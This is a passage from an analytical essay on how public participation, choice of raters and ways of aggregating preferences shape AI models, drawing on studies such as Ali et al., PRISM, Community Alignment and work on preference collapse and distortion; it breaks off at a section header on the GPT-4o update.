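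Kidney exchange is another early example. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets allow the same number, so the algorithm needs a way to choose between them. In 2018, Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked people online to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each type of patient, with the same kind of formula that developers use for reward models. They then had the algorithm break ties in favor of patients with higher weights.

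In simulations of this small system, using people's answers to set priorities changed which patients received kidneys, compared with giving no one priority. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as they ranked the types of patient in the same order. But the people who answered weren't selected for being patients or donors, so they were closer to hired raters than to affected users. Someone waiting for a kidney might weigh drinking habits differently.

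### Dutch Wikipedia writes its rule and its model together

In these cases the participants had, or could quickly form, a view about what the system should do. The volunteers who write the Dutch Wikipedia had been trying since 2004 to agree on a scale for article quality, but had settled only on what counted as the very worst and the very best. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they produced a scale while helping to build an AI model that grades articles from A to E.

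The English Wikipedia already had a scale and a model, but the Dutch editors didn't want to adopt them. So the developers and a few editors started with a deliberately crude scale, in which a C-grade article was one between 3,000 and 5,000 bytes long. The developers trained a model on this scale and posted its grades for 100 articles so that people could criticize them. One editor wrote that an article seemed to meet the criteria for a C but deserved a D, because it was mostly a summary and relied on a single report. Comments like this led to a second version of the scale, in which a C required an information box and a D required at least one source.

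The editors next tried to apply their new rules. Three people graded each of 100 articles and disagreed on 56. When they discussed why, they found that some editors had applied the rule about sources very strictly, marking down articles that seemed good but listed their sources in an old-fashioned way. The editors then decided to require a source only from grade C upward and to accept a general reference at the end of the article. The developers trained the third model partly on articles that the editors had regraded under this rule.

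We can trace this request through nearly every step. Editors objected to a grade, changed the written rule, regraded articles and supplied the new data for training. The final model, trained on only 160 articles, gave the right grade 80.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common grades. Halfaker and colleagues don't report how many articles the third model graded differently from the second, so we don't know how much the behavior changed. They could easily find out by running both models on the same articles.

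Participation gave this system a goal more than it changed one, because there was hardly a goal beforehand. The crude first scale is the nearest thing to what the developers would have used alone, and the final one was clearly different. The editors worked out the final rule along the way by looking at grades that seemed wrong. One of them collected these grades on a page named after "strange ducks", a Dutch expression for things that don't belong. A survey at the beginning would have recorded the disagreement the editors had already had for 15 years.

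### The developer still decides which input counts

One objection to all this work is that whoever runs the exercise decides what to do with people's input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose whom to ask, which statements to start with, what to remove and where to set the cut-off. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they wanted to be sure that the training method would still work.

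This process can exclude some views entirely. *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its first nine months of such projects, describes rewriting or deleting statements that the organizers couldn't act on. In a project with OpenAI, for example, one participant wrote that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. By contrast, a farmer who objects to a new crop variety can choose not to plant it. The Collective Intelligence Project also concedes that most participation of this kind is advisory and creates little accountability. It quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment of "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values".

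A good way to test the objection is to look for a case in which the public got something the company didn't want. None of the three OpenAI examples qualifies. The Model Spec already allowed political speeches for a general audience, and OpenAI was already exploring erotica. The two sides disagreed about tailored political content, and OpenAI's view prevailed. Other edits may have involved larger concessions, but these three are what we would expect if the public had influence only where the company was already willing to move. The votes in Anthropic's experiment had more influence because a fixed rule turned them into a constitution, but the resulting model was built for research.

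OpenAI gives several reasons for making the final decision itself. Its participants judged one conversation at a time, but some dangers appear only when millions of people use a system. They also didn't have to weigh competing goals, such as allowing erotica and protecting children. The model may be unable to determine what a user intends, so a rule that sounds sensible may be impossible to apply. The participants, 1,000 English readers, are also a small and unusual sample of the world's population. In its 2026 post, OpenAI adds that nobody can keep all of a model's behavior and its consequences in mind, so people from many departments review each change.

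The point about scale seems right to me as far as it goes, and the letter about the mayor shows why. A participant who ranks the possible answers judges them as the person requesting the letter would, and may be delighted with a manipulative one. The neighbor who will receive the letter is also affected but wasn't consulted. That is a reason to ask the neighbors too, or to tell participants what would happen if a million people made the same request. It isn't a reason for the company to decide alone, particularly when its review also weighs product changes already under way. Outsiders can't tell whether a given refusal protected the public or the company's product plan.

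Developers could limit their own discretion without giving it up. Before asking anyone, they could announce which rules are open to change and how much support a change would need, and then publish a reason for each proposed change they reject. OpenAI has done part of this by releasing its data and explaining why it rejected some changes. The Dutch Wikipedians had a more basic protection, since the model's grades appeared only for editors who chose to switch them on.

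## Changing who rates the answers

Affected users can also influence a model without changing its written rules, by supplying the ratings that train it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly by training a copy of the same model on each group's ratings.

### One pool of answers, several groups of raters

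The participants were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. They rated 1,761 answers that a model without safety training had written to questions about gender. Many of the questions were hostile, such as why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. Each participant rated five randomly chosen answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings in all.

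The groups rated differently on average. Men were less likely than women to call an answer toxic (odds ratio 0.82). Ali and colleagues describe this as men finding the answers 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a reduction in the odds. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of comparable men would. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call an answer emotionally aware (odds ratio 1.27), and Black participants were more likely than White participants to do so (1.44). If 40% of liberals and 40% of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 46% of comparable conservatives and 49% of comparable Black participants would.

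The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model on each group's ratings, meaning that they gave an existing model some further training. For each comparison, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of higher- and lower-rated answers. The researchers repeated each comparison on seven fairly small base models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the new answers. Ali and colleagues found these differences, averaged over the seven:

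| Raters compared | Trait scored | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +4.9 points |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +4.6 points |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −3.5 points |

Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and emotional awareness is the percentage of answers that the scorer classified as aware. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, from 3.4 to 5.0 points.) All three differences were statistically significant, but none came with a significant difference in the other trait. For example, the model trained on women's toxicity ratings was about as emotionally aware as the one trained on men's.

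### Different wishes, or a different way of rating

Surprisingly, conservatives and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings gave less emotionally aware answers.

A rater's generosity doesn't by itself affect what a model learns. Suppose a liberal rates two answers 2 and 4, and a conservative rates them 3 and 5. The conservative's ratings are a point higher, but both raters prefer the second answer, so they produce the same training pair. The gaps in average ratings are therefore poor evidence that the groups would train different models. The models would differ only if the groups ranked the answers differently, or if one group ranked them more consistently and so gave the model a clearer signal.

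The scorer may also have favored one side. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as liberals would, a model trained on liberals' ratings will score higher even if conservatives would find the other model's answers more aware. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of them, but we don't know whether the experts judge awareness more like liberals or conservatives. To test for this bias, liberals and conservatives could score both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, that would be good evidence that the groups wanted different things.

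The two groups in a comparison also didn't rate exactly the same answers. Each person saw only five answers from a shared pool of 1,761. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness in total, so they covered less than half the pool, and an equal number of ratings from White participants would have covered a partly different set. Some of the 4.6 points may come from which answers each group happened to see.

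Repeating the training on seven base models can show that the two sets of ratings really do produce different models. It can't show that ratings from other women and men would differ in the same way, because all seven models learned from the same two sets. A useful check would be to split the women at random into two halves and train a model on each half's ratings. If those two models also differed by 3 points, the gap between women and men would be weak evidence of a gender difference.

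The women often disagreed with one another about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both women and men. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) similarly reports that, across several sets of ratings, knowing people's demographics generally did little to help predict their individual ratings, although political affiliation was very informative in one set of opinion questions. A developer who recruits more women may shift the average rating, but shouldn't expect any one woman's ratings to represent those of the others.

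The participants also weren't affected users in any specific sense. They were panel members judging answers to other people's questions, and all the questions concerned gender, where men and women may be more likely than usual to disagree. The experiment shows that changing the raters can change a model, but not how much a bank's chatbot would change if the bank's customers rated its answers instead of a panel.

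### Scales, votes and discarded ratings

Ali and colleagues also held the raters constant and varied what they did with the ratings. All of these models learned from toxicity ratings, and the table shows how much less toxic they were than the same models without the training:

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, five-point scale | 24.2 points |
| Every rating kept, three-point scale | 22.5 points |
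| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 19.8 points |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | 15.8 points |
| One rater's rating per answer | 14.6 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did (a gap of 8.4 points), and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the two-point scale did (4.4 points). Both gaps were larger than the 3.5 points between women's and men's ratings. The choice of algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained for both traits at once on the same data, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) cut it by 2.0.

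Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information that majority voting discards. I doubt that disagreement is what helped, because averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one number per answer and hides who disagreed. The improvement seems to have come from using every rater's score in some form. Majority voting was also badly suited to this data. With about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, there was often no majority, and the researchers then broke the tie at random. That may be why majority voting did barely better than relying on a single rater.

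Full consensus probably did poorly simply because raters agreed exactly on only about 15% of answers, which left roughly 260 of the 1,761 to learn from. The two-point scale also had less data, because the researchers merged the original five-point ratings into two and dropped the neutral ones. Raters given only two options from the start might have answered differently.

These comparisons all concern toxicity, where training had a large effect and the raters' gender accounted for a small part of it. But training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that trait by only 8.3 points, and the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 4.9 points, more than half of that gain. The choice of raters may matter more than the choice of scale for emotional awareness, but the researchers didn't vary the scale or the handling of disagreement for that trait.

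The two traits also changed together. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, almost as much as training on awareness ratings did. A developer therefore couldn't assume that a model had become more emotionally aware because raters were judging emotional awareness.

### Choosing among finished models

Much of the other evidence on raters' identity comes from people comparing existing models, which is the AI version of participatory varietal selection. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. All of those models have since been superseded. Participants chose their own topics and scored up to four models' replies to their opening message.

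The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places when only ratings from Africa were counted, and another fell seven places when only ratings from Asia were. Some of this was chance, since rankings based on 100 people varied a good deal from sample to sample. Some of it may reflect what people talked about, because models that did well on controversial topics often did worse on everyday ones.

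Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people pick one model for everybody. When only American men picked, the US population as a whole tended to get a model it liked less than when a representative 100 picked. When only White participants picked, the population as a whole did better but people who weren't White did worse. No choice suited everyone, since even the most popular model would be an American participant's favorite out of four only 45% of the time.

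More recent models divide people too. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and Britain compare 28 models in conversation. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. (The researchers work for Prolific, which has an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Many of the lower-ranked models were also close to tied, so their ranks could shift easily.)

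Ali and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of age on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness, although participants in their fifties found the answers less helpful. The group differences that matter evidently depend on what people are judging, so a developer can't assume that balancing a panel on the demographics that mattered in one study will be enough for another task.

Neither Kirk's team nor Petrova's trained a model on different groups' ratings. Their results show that different people would choose different models from a given set, which is a difference in S, but they don't measure R.

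### Answers that nobody can pick

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the chatbot offers four secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the best of those. Recruiting more religious raters wouldn't make the ratings favor religious content, because the chosen reply would have no more of it than the others.

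To investigate how common this problem is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, each with four possible answers. The researchers had selected three of the four to express contrasting values and a balance between them. The contrasts included traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus individual self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country.

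The 21 models the researchers tested varied much less. Their English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, as developers usually have it do when collecting ratings, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. That is about what we'd expect if 4% of single answers were traditional (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). In the other 85% of sets, a rater with traditional values had no traditional answer to choose. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help.

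Asking a model for variety broadened the range of values in its answers. When it was told to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, without naming any, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this variety affected training. They used the opening messages from the PRISM conversations and replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always picked the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition. Only the answers on offer changed between tests. With independently written answers, even when they came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value hardly more than the original models did, winning about half of the comparisons. The win rate rose to between 70% and 90% when a single model wrote deliberately varied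 answers.

The AI judge applied a single standard far more consistently than any human group could, yet it had almost no effect when the answers were too alike, and ordinary raters would presumably have had even less. The same judge also scored the finished models, so the win rates measure how well the models learned its standard of tradition, which may differ from a religious person's. This matters less when comparing sets of answers, since any mistakes by the judge applied to all of them.

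Researchers disagree about how uniform models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that different models tend to converge on similar ideas when a question has no single right answer. In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and nearly all of them seemed to compare it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest included pickpockets, sculptors, glaciers and many other images, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also note that two answers to the same question will look similar on a computer's measure even when their ideas differ. After allowing for that, they still found some excess similarity, though less than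 the original paper implied.

Most language models can already give the missing answers but seldom do so without being asked. Schaeffer and colleagues and Zhang's team both found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Developers should change the prompt before spending money on a more diverse panel, because otherwise the new raters may have no new answers to choose from.

Ali and colleagues had varied their answers in a similar way, by telling the model to answer some questions as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. This gave men and women, or liberals and conservatives, answers they could disagree about. If the same groups had rated a commercial chatbot's usual answers, their ratings might have trained nearly identical models.

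Zhang and colleagues used the varied method to collect Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. Researchers could use these judgments to improve on Ali's experiment by comparing groups that saw identical answers, but Zhang's team didn't train separate models for different groups of annotators.

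### How far the barley result carries over

In the Syrian barley experiment, who did the selecting affected the results, but the conditions of selection affected them more. Ali's toxicity results show a similar pattern. The raters' gender made a difference of 3.5 points, the scale made a difference of 4.4, and how disagreement was handled made a difference of 8.4.

The ranking of effects in Ali's study depends partly on which alternatives we compare. The difference between keeping every rating and averaging them was only 1.3 points, less than the effect of gender, but the difference between keeping every rating and requiring full consensus was more than 20 points. A developer who already averages ratings may gain more from changing the raters than from further refining how the ratings are handled.

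The conditions also differed in kind. Moving to a dry field changed the barley itself, and so what people could see and what they wanted. In Ali's study, everyone read the same pool of answers in the same sort of survey, and the researchers varied only what they did with the ratings afterwards. The breeding equivalent would be to reduce farmers' scores to yes or no, or to ignore every plot they disagreed about. To copy the move from station to field, researchers would have to let people rate answers to their own questions at the time they needed them, and compare those ratings with the same people's ratings in a survey.

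The barley experiment is one reason to expect this to matter. Ceccarelli and colleagues found that the farmers' selections were more diverse in their own fields than on the research stations. If raters behave similarly, two groups that seem to agree in a survey could want quite different answers when using the system, and studies like Ali's would underestimate how much the choice of raters matters.

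## Combining ratings that conflict

A developer who wants affected users to have more say might raise their share of the raters from 10% to 40%. If these users disagree with the other raters, the trained model may still behave almost exactly as before. The reward model pools everyone's comparisons into one score per answer, and the next stage of training can make the model almost always give the higher-scoring answer, even when its lead is small.

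### How 60% of the votes can become 98% of the answers

Suppose raters choose between two answers, A and B, to the same question. With enough votes, the difference between the two rewards settles at the log-odds of the vote:

gap = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

In the next stage, β is the usual symbol for the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a small β lets the model move further. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, then:

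odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(gap / β)

With β = 0.1, this raises the odds of the vote to the tenth power. For a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the results are:

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | Almost always |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

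When the share of raters who prefer answer B rises from 10% to 40%, the system goes from almost never giving B to giving it about 2% of the time. At 55%, it gives B 88% of the time. New raters therefore have little effect unless they bring the vote close to even.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme version "preference collapse". With no penalty, even a 51–49 vote for A would produce a model that always gives A. They show that the problem remains even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so collecting more or better ratings won't fix it. Direct preference optimization, the method Ali and colleagues used, uses the same formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the method's implied reward as β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's.

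Setting β to 1 would reproduce the vote exactly, but only if the starting model produced both answers equally often. Suppose it gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the traditional one. Training with β = 1 raises the share of traditional answers only to 6%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 71%. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its original answers, even when most raters prefer something else.

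Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the model's answers match the split in the vote. In tests on two small models, this cut a measure of the mismatch by 29% and 41%. But matching the vote doesn't necessarily please more people. If 60% of users prefer A and the model gives A at random 60% of the time, only 52% of users get the answer they prefer (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if the model always gave A.

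Real training won't follow the table exactly. Developers may stop training before the optimum, the reward model carries over what it learned from other questions, and the language model may produce a third answer that both sides like.

### What a win rate leaves out

When there are more than two answers, the reward model must combine all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

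Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Win rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B comes first, although most raters prefer A to B. Fitting the usual formula to these votes puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A, and with β = 0.1 the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. Without C in the pool, the model would have given A 98% of the time. B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but the result depends on whether the pool contains an answer that every rater thinks is worse than B.

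Win rates also omit most of the information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each, because it wastes their time, and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. Including it would help users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of them would vote against it.

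The reward model's ranking matches average benefit when, roughly, no answer is more divisive than the others. Otherwise it may not, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from anonymous comparisons. A comparison also can't show that a rater would have been happy with either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that even methods designed for diverse raters can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

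Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit users can lose this way. They assume that each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. They also assume that users' choices follow the reward model's usual formula, with the gap in scores replaced by k times the difference in benefit, so a larger k makes choices more reliable. With k = 5, a user who gains 0.2 more from A chooses it 73% of the time, and a user who gains 1.0 more chooses it 99% of the time. The second user has five times as much at stake but only about twice the influence, measured by wins minus losses.

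Their measure, distortion, is the best average benefit a model could have provided divided by the average benefit the trained model does provide. A perfect method scores 1. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5, this limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the benefit they could have had. Nash learning achieves this limit by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix beats head to head. Standard training can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with k.

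In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more optimistic about standard training. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people rate and the answers the starting model tends to write. Without that mismatch, standard training with a cap on rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This complicates the advice to show raters deliberately varied answers, because such answers add some mismatch, though Oko and colleagues find that the resulting loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. All these figures are for the worst possible population of users, and a real chatbot's users may lose far less.

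### When everyone agrees and the model still gets it wrong

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it must generalize from properties such as length or warmth. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that this can violate a basic rule of voting called Pareto optimality, which requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A. They studied linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its properties, and assumed that each rater also scores answers this way. Even under that assumption, standard training can violate the rule. It can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when that ranking is consistent and the reward model could express it.

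Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single rater. Suppose the rater cares a lot about accuracy and slightly prefers longer answers. There are three answers, one long and two short. The short ones are nearly the same length, and the rater prefers the one that is slightly shorter but slightly more accurate. Two of the three possible comparisons involve a big difference in length, so if the total size of the weights is limited, training puts nearly all of the weight on length. The reward model then ranks the less accurate short answer above the other, against the rater's preference. With several raters, disagreement alone limits the weights, because large weights produce confident predictions, which training penalizes heavily whenever a rater disagrees.

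More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also show that linear models are Pareto optimal in an idealized case where the comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly, although the models can still fail to follow the majority's ranking. Another option is to change the training rule. Ge and colleagues designed one that satisfies both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates them less often than standard training.

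The proofs show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are in a large commercial reward model. A developer could find out by collecting the pairs on which all raters agreed and counting how many the reward model ranks in the opposite order.

### Steering a model by choosing who rates what

Large rating projects usually give each person only a small share of the answers, so someone has to decide who rates what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested whether that decision could steer a model even when every rater is honest. Suppose Alice tends to call health answers unsafe, and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe. If Alice rates a health answer and Bob rates a political one, the developer will probably collect two "unsafe" ratings. If they swap answers, the developer will probably collect two "safe" ratings. Either way, each person rates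 one answer and each answer gets one rating, so a count of participation would be the same.

The researchers used existing data in which each person had rated many items, and selected ratings as if each person had seen only a few. In one test, 104 people each supplied three ratings of chatbot conversations, and each conversation got three ratings from a fixed gender mix. An algorithm used each person's ratings of 100 other conversations to assign raters in a way that would collect as many "unsafe" ratings as possible. The share of new conversations flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher for a small language model trained on those ratings than for models trained on ratings from random assignments.

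That was by far the largest effect. The increase was 5 points on a different split of the same data, and 9 and 6 points in two designs using a larger collection of conversations, though the 6 could have been chance. Random assignment also mattered. In the largest design, models trained on different assignments gave different results for 13% of conversations on average, although the same people had done the same amount of work.

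Using 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos, the researchers could steer a model's predictions in either direction by choosing who rated which videos. Predicted hazard rose by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or fell by 3.5, depending on the assignment. This gap disappeared when they scrambled which past videos each person's ratings belonged to, which shows that the algorithm was relying on what kind of video each person judged harshly. Knowing that someone is harsh about everything wouldn't help, because that person supplies the same number of ratings under any assignment.

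Liu and colleagues also proved that whoever assigns pairs of answers to raters can, in some cases, determine which answer wins each comparison. In their example, 27 people compare three answers, and the true majority on each of the three pairs is 15 to 12. If each person judges only one pair, the assigner can make each result either 7 to 2 for the true majority's choice or 6 to 3 against it, in any combination.

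A developer could therefore recruit many affected users but mostly send them questions on which they agree with everyone else. Fixing half of the assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored people's past ratings, reduced the gap between the upward and downward video models from 7.0 points to 2.8. Requiring each person to rate a set mix of content also narrowed the gap for videos but had no clear benefit for text.

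### Weighing people by how a decision affects them

Instead of giving every rating the same weight, a developer could give more weight to people who would otherwise lose out. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how to do this. They first estimate each person's preferences from that person's own choices, as a list of weights on the properties of the options, θ. They then describe a model by its impact, ψ, which lists how much of each property its choices deliver compared with flipping a coin. A person's welfare is the two lists multiplied item by item and added up:

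welfare of person n = θₙ · ψ

Because this is a simple sum, the developer can find the impact that gives the highest average welfare while keeping everyone above some minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is the same as maximizing a weighted average in which person n has the weight:

wₙ + ηₙ

Here wₙ is the person's ordinary weight, and ηₙ is extra weight that goes only to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

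The choice of minimum can determine whether users gain anything on average. In the invented Pell Grant case, compared with flipping a coin, always including the information leaves well-off users 0.5 points worse off and poorer users 10 points better off, for an average gain of 1.6 points. A rule that nobody may do worse than a coin flip forbids that small loss, so the chatbot has to flip the coin and the whole gain disappears. A minimum gives up less of the gain when the chatbot answers many kinds of questions, because people can make up on one kind what they lose on another.

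The researchers applied the method to choices about kidney patients, food donations, moral dilemmas involving vehicles, and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 of the Community Alignment project's annotators. Some of them did worse than a coin flip under standard pooled training, and some did so even under the model with the highest average welfare. Setting a minimum welfare level protected them but lowered the average, and higher minimums lowered it more. A small number of the protected people accounted for this drop. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which properties were good and differed in how much they cared about them, so there was less conflict to resolve.

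Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a model from pooled training affects each person, on average, as if it answered every question by copying a randomly chosen rater. This differs from the worked example, where a 60–40 vote led to 98% for A, because the model in their proof chooses between answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, without the later optimization that exaggerates them. The proof also assumes linear preferences and the same mix of questions in training as in use.

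"Welfare" here means how well the model's choices fit a person's preferences, which can differ greatly from how the decision affects that person's life. A rater who thinks the younger patient should get a kidney loses little if the older one gets it, while the younger patient may die. The method also infers how strongly people care from how consistently they choose, so a careful rater can seem to have more at stake than one who rushed. To weigh people by their actual stakes, a developer would need information from outside the ratings, such as who is on the waiting list. Asking people how much they care would give them a reason to exaggerate.

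### What the other remedies cost

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that equal weighting, protecting the worst-off, consensus and deliberation each express a different moral priority. A developer has to choose among them on moral as well as technical grounds.

The least disruptive change is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on comparisons that raters had judged half by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version that predicted a range did worse, at 32%, but scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut the figure to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, down from 68%. The range shows where ratings conflict, but someone still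 has to decide how to handle the conflict. Scoring by the bottom of the range suits safety, but on a question of taste it could let a few strong objectors block an answer that most people like.

Giving different groups different answers avoids much of the compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person contributed one simulated comparison, and the groups were based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. A parallel test used an AI model's ratings of six answers to a science question, given while it played different personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst:

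| What people receive | Coffee | Answers to a question |
|---|---|---|
| A mix that depends on their groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One mix for everyone, from Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Options at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With one mix for everyone, the worst-off group of coffee drinkers got about 78% of the benefit that the best single mix for them would have provided. They would have done better with coffees served at random. When the mix depended on people's groups, the worst-off group got about 93%.

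Using groups requires the developer to know which ones each rater and each later user belongs to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says this information is often missing. Small groups also need a lot of data. Under Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, a group that makes up 1% of raters needs 50 times as many comparisons in total as a group that makes up half. Groups also help only if their members want similar things, and the women rating toxicity in Ali's study often didn't. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead describes each rater as a blend of a few shared reward models, but this requires tracking individuals.

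Discussion can remove some conflicts before anyone rates. The Dutch Wikipedia editors found that part of their disagreement came from reading the same rule differently, and they fixed the rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AI tools that help groups look for shared positions. But discussion takes far more of each person's time than rating does, so fewer people can take part. Whoever runs the discussion can also influence the result.

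Bargaining can help when people understand each other and still disagree. Suppose parents care most about how a school's chatbot discusses sex, and teachers care most about how it handles homework. If everyone votes on each topic separately, the larger group may win both. In a bargain, each group can give way on the topic it cares less about, so strong preferences count without anyone having to measure them. But the groups need good representatives. When Rwandan communities chose people to select beans, some of those chosen were better connected than they were knowledgeable about beans.

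Breeders can sometimes avoid the compromise. Farmers at Geregera and Adet could grow the Ethiopian wheat family that suited those sites, while farmers at Kulumsa, which it didn't suit, grew something else. Every extra variety needs its own trials and seed, whereas an extra version of a chatbot may need only different instructions. But separate versions work only when one person's version doesn't affect other people. A charity can't send the same donation to two places, and a manipulative letter reaches its target whichever version wrote it. In such cases the developer still has to decide whose preferences to override.

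## Learning from users' reactions during use

Most people who influence a chatbot do so by using it, without ever seeing its rules or joining a paid rater panel. They press a thumbs-up button, come back the next day, or rephrase a question that the chatbot misunderstood, and the developer can train on the records. This method reaches far more people than any survey, and they judge answers to their own questions during real use. But reacting takes almost no thought, and many users may not realize they are taking part.

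### The GPT-4o update

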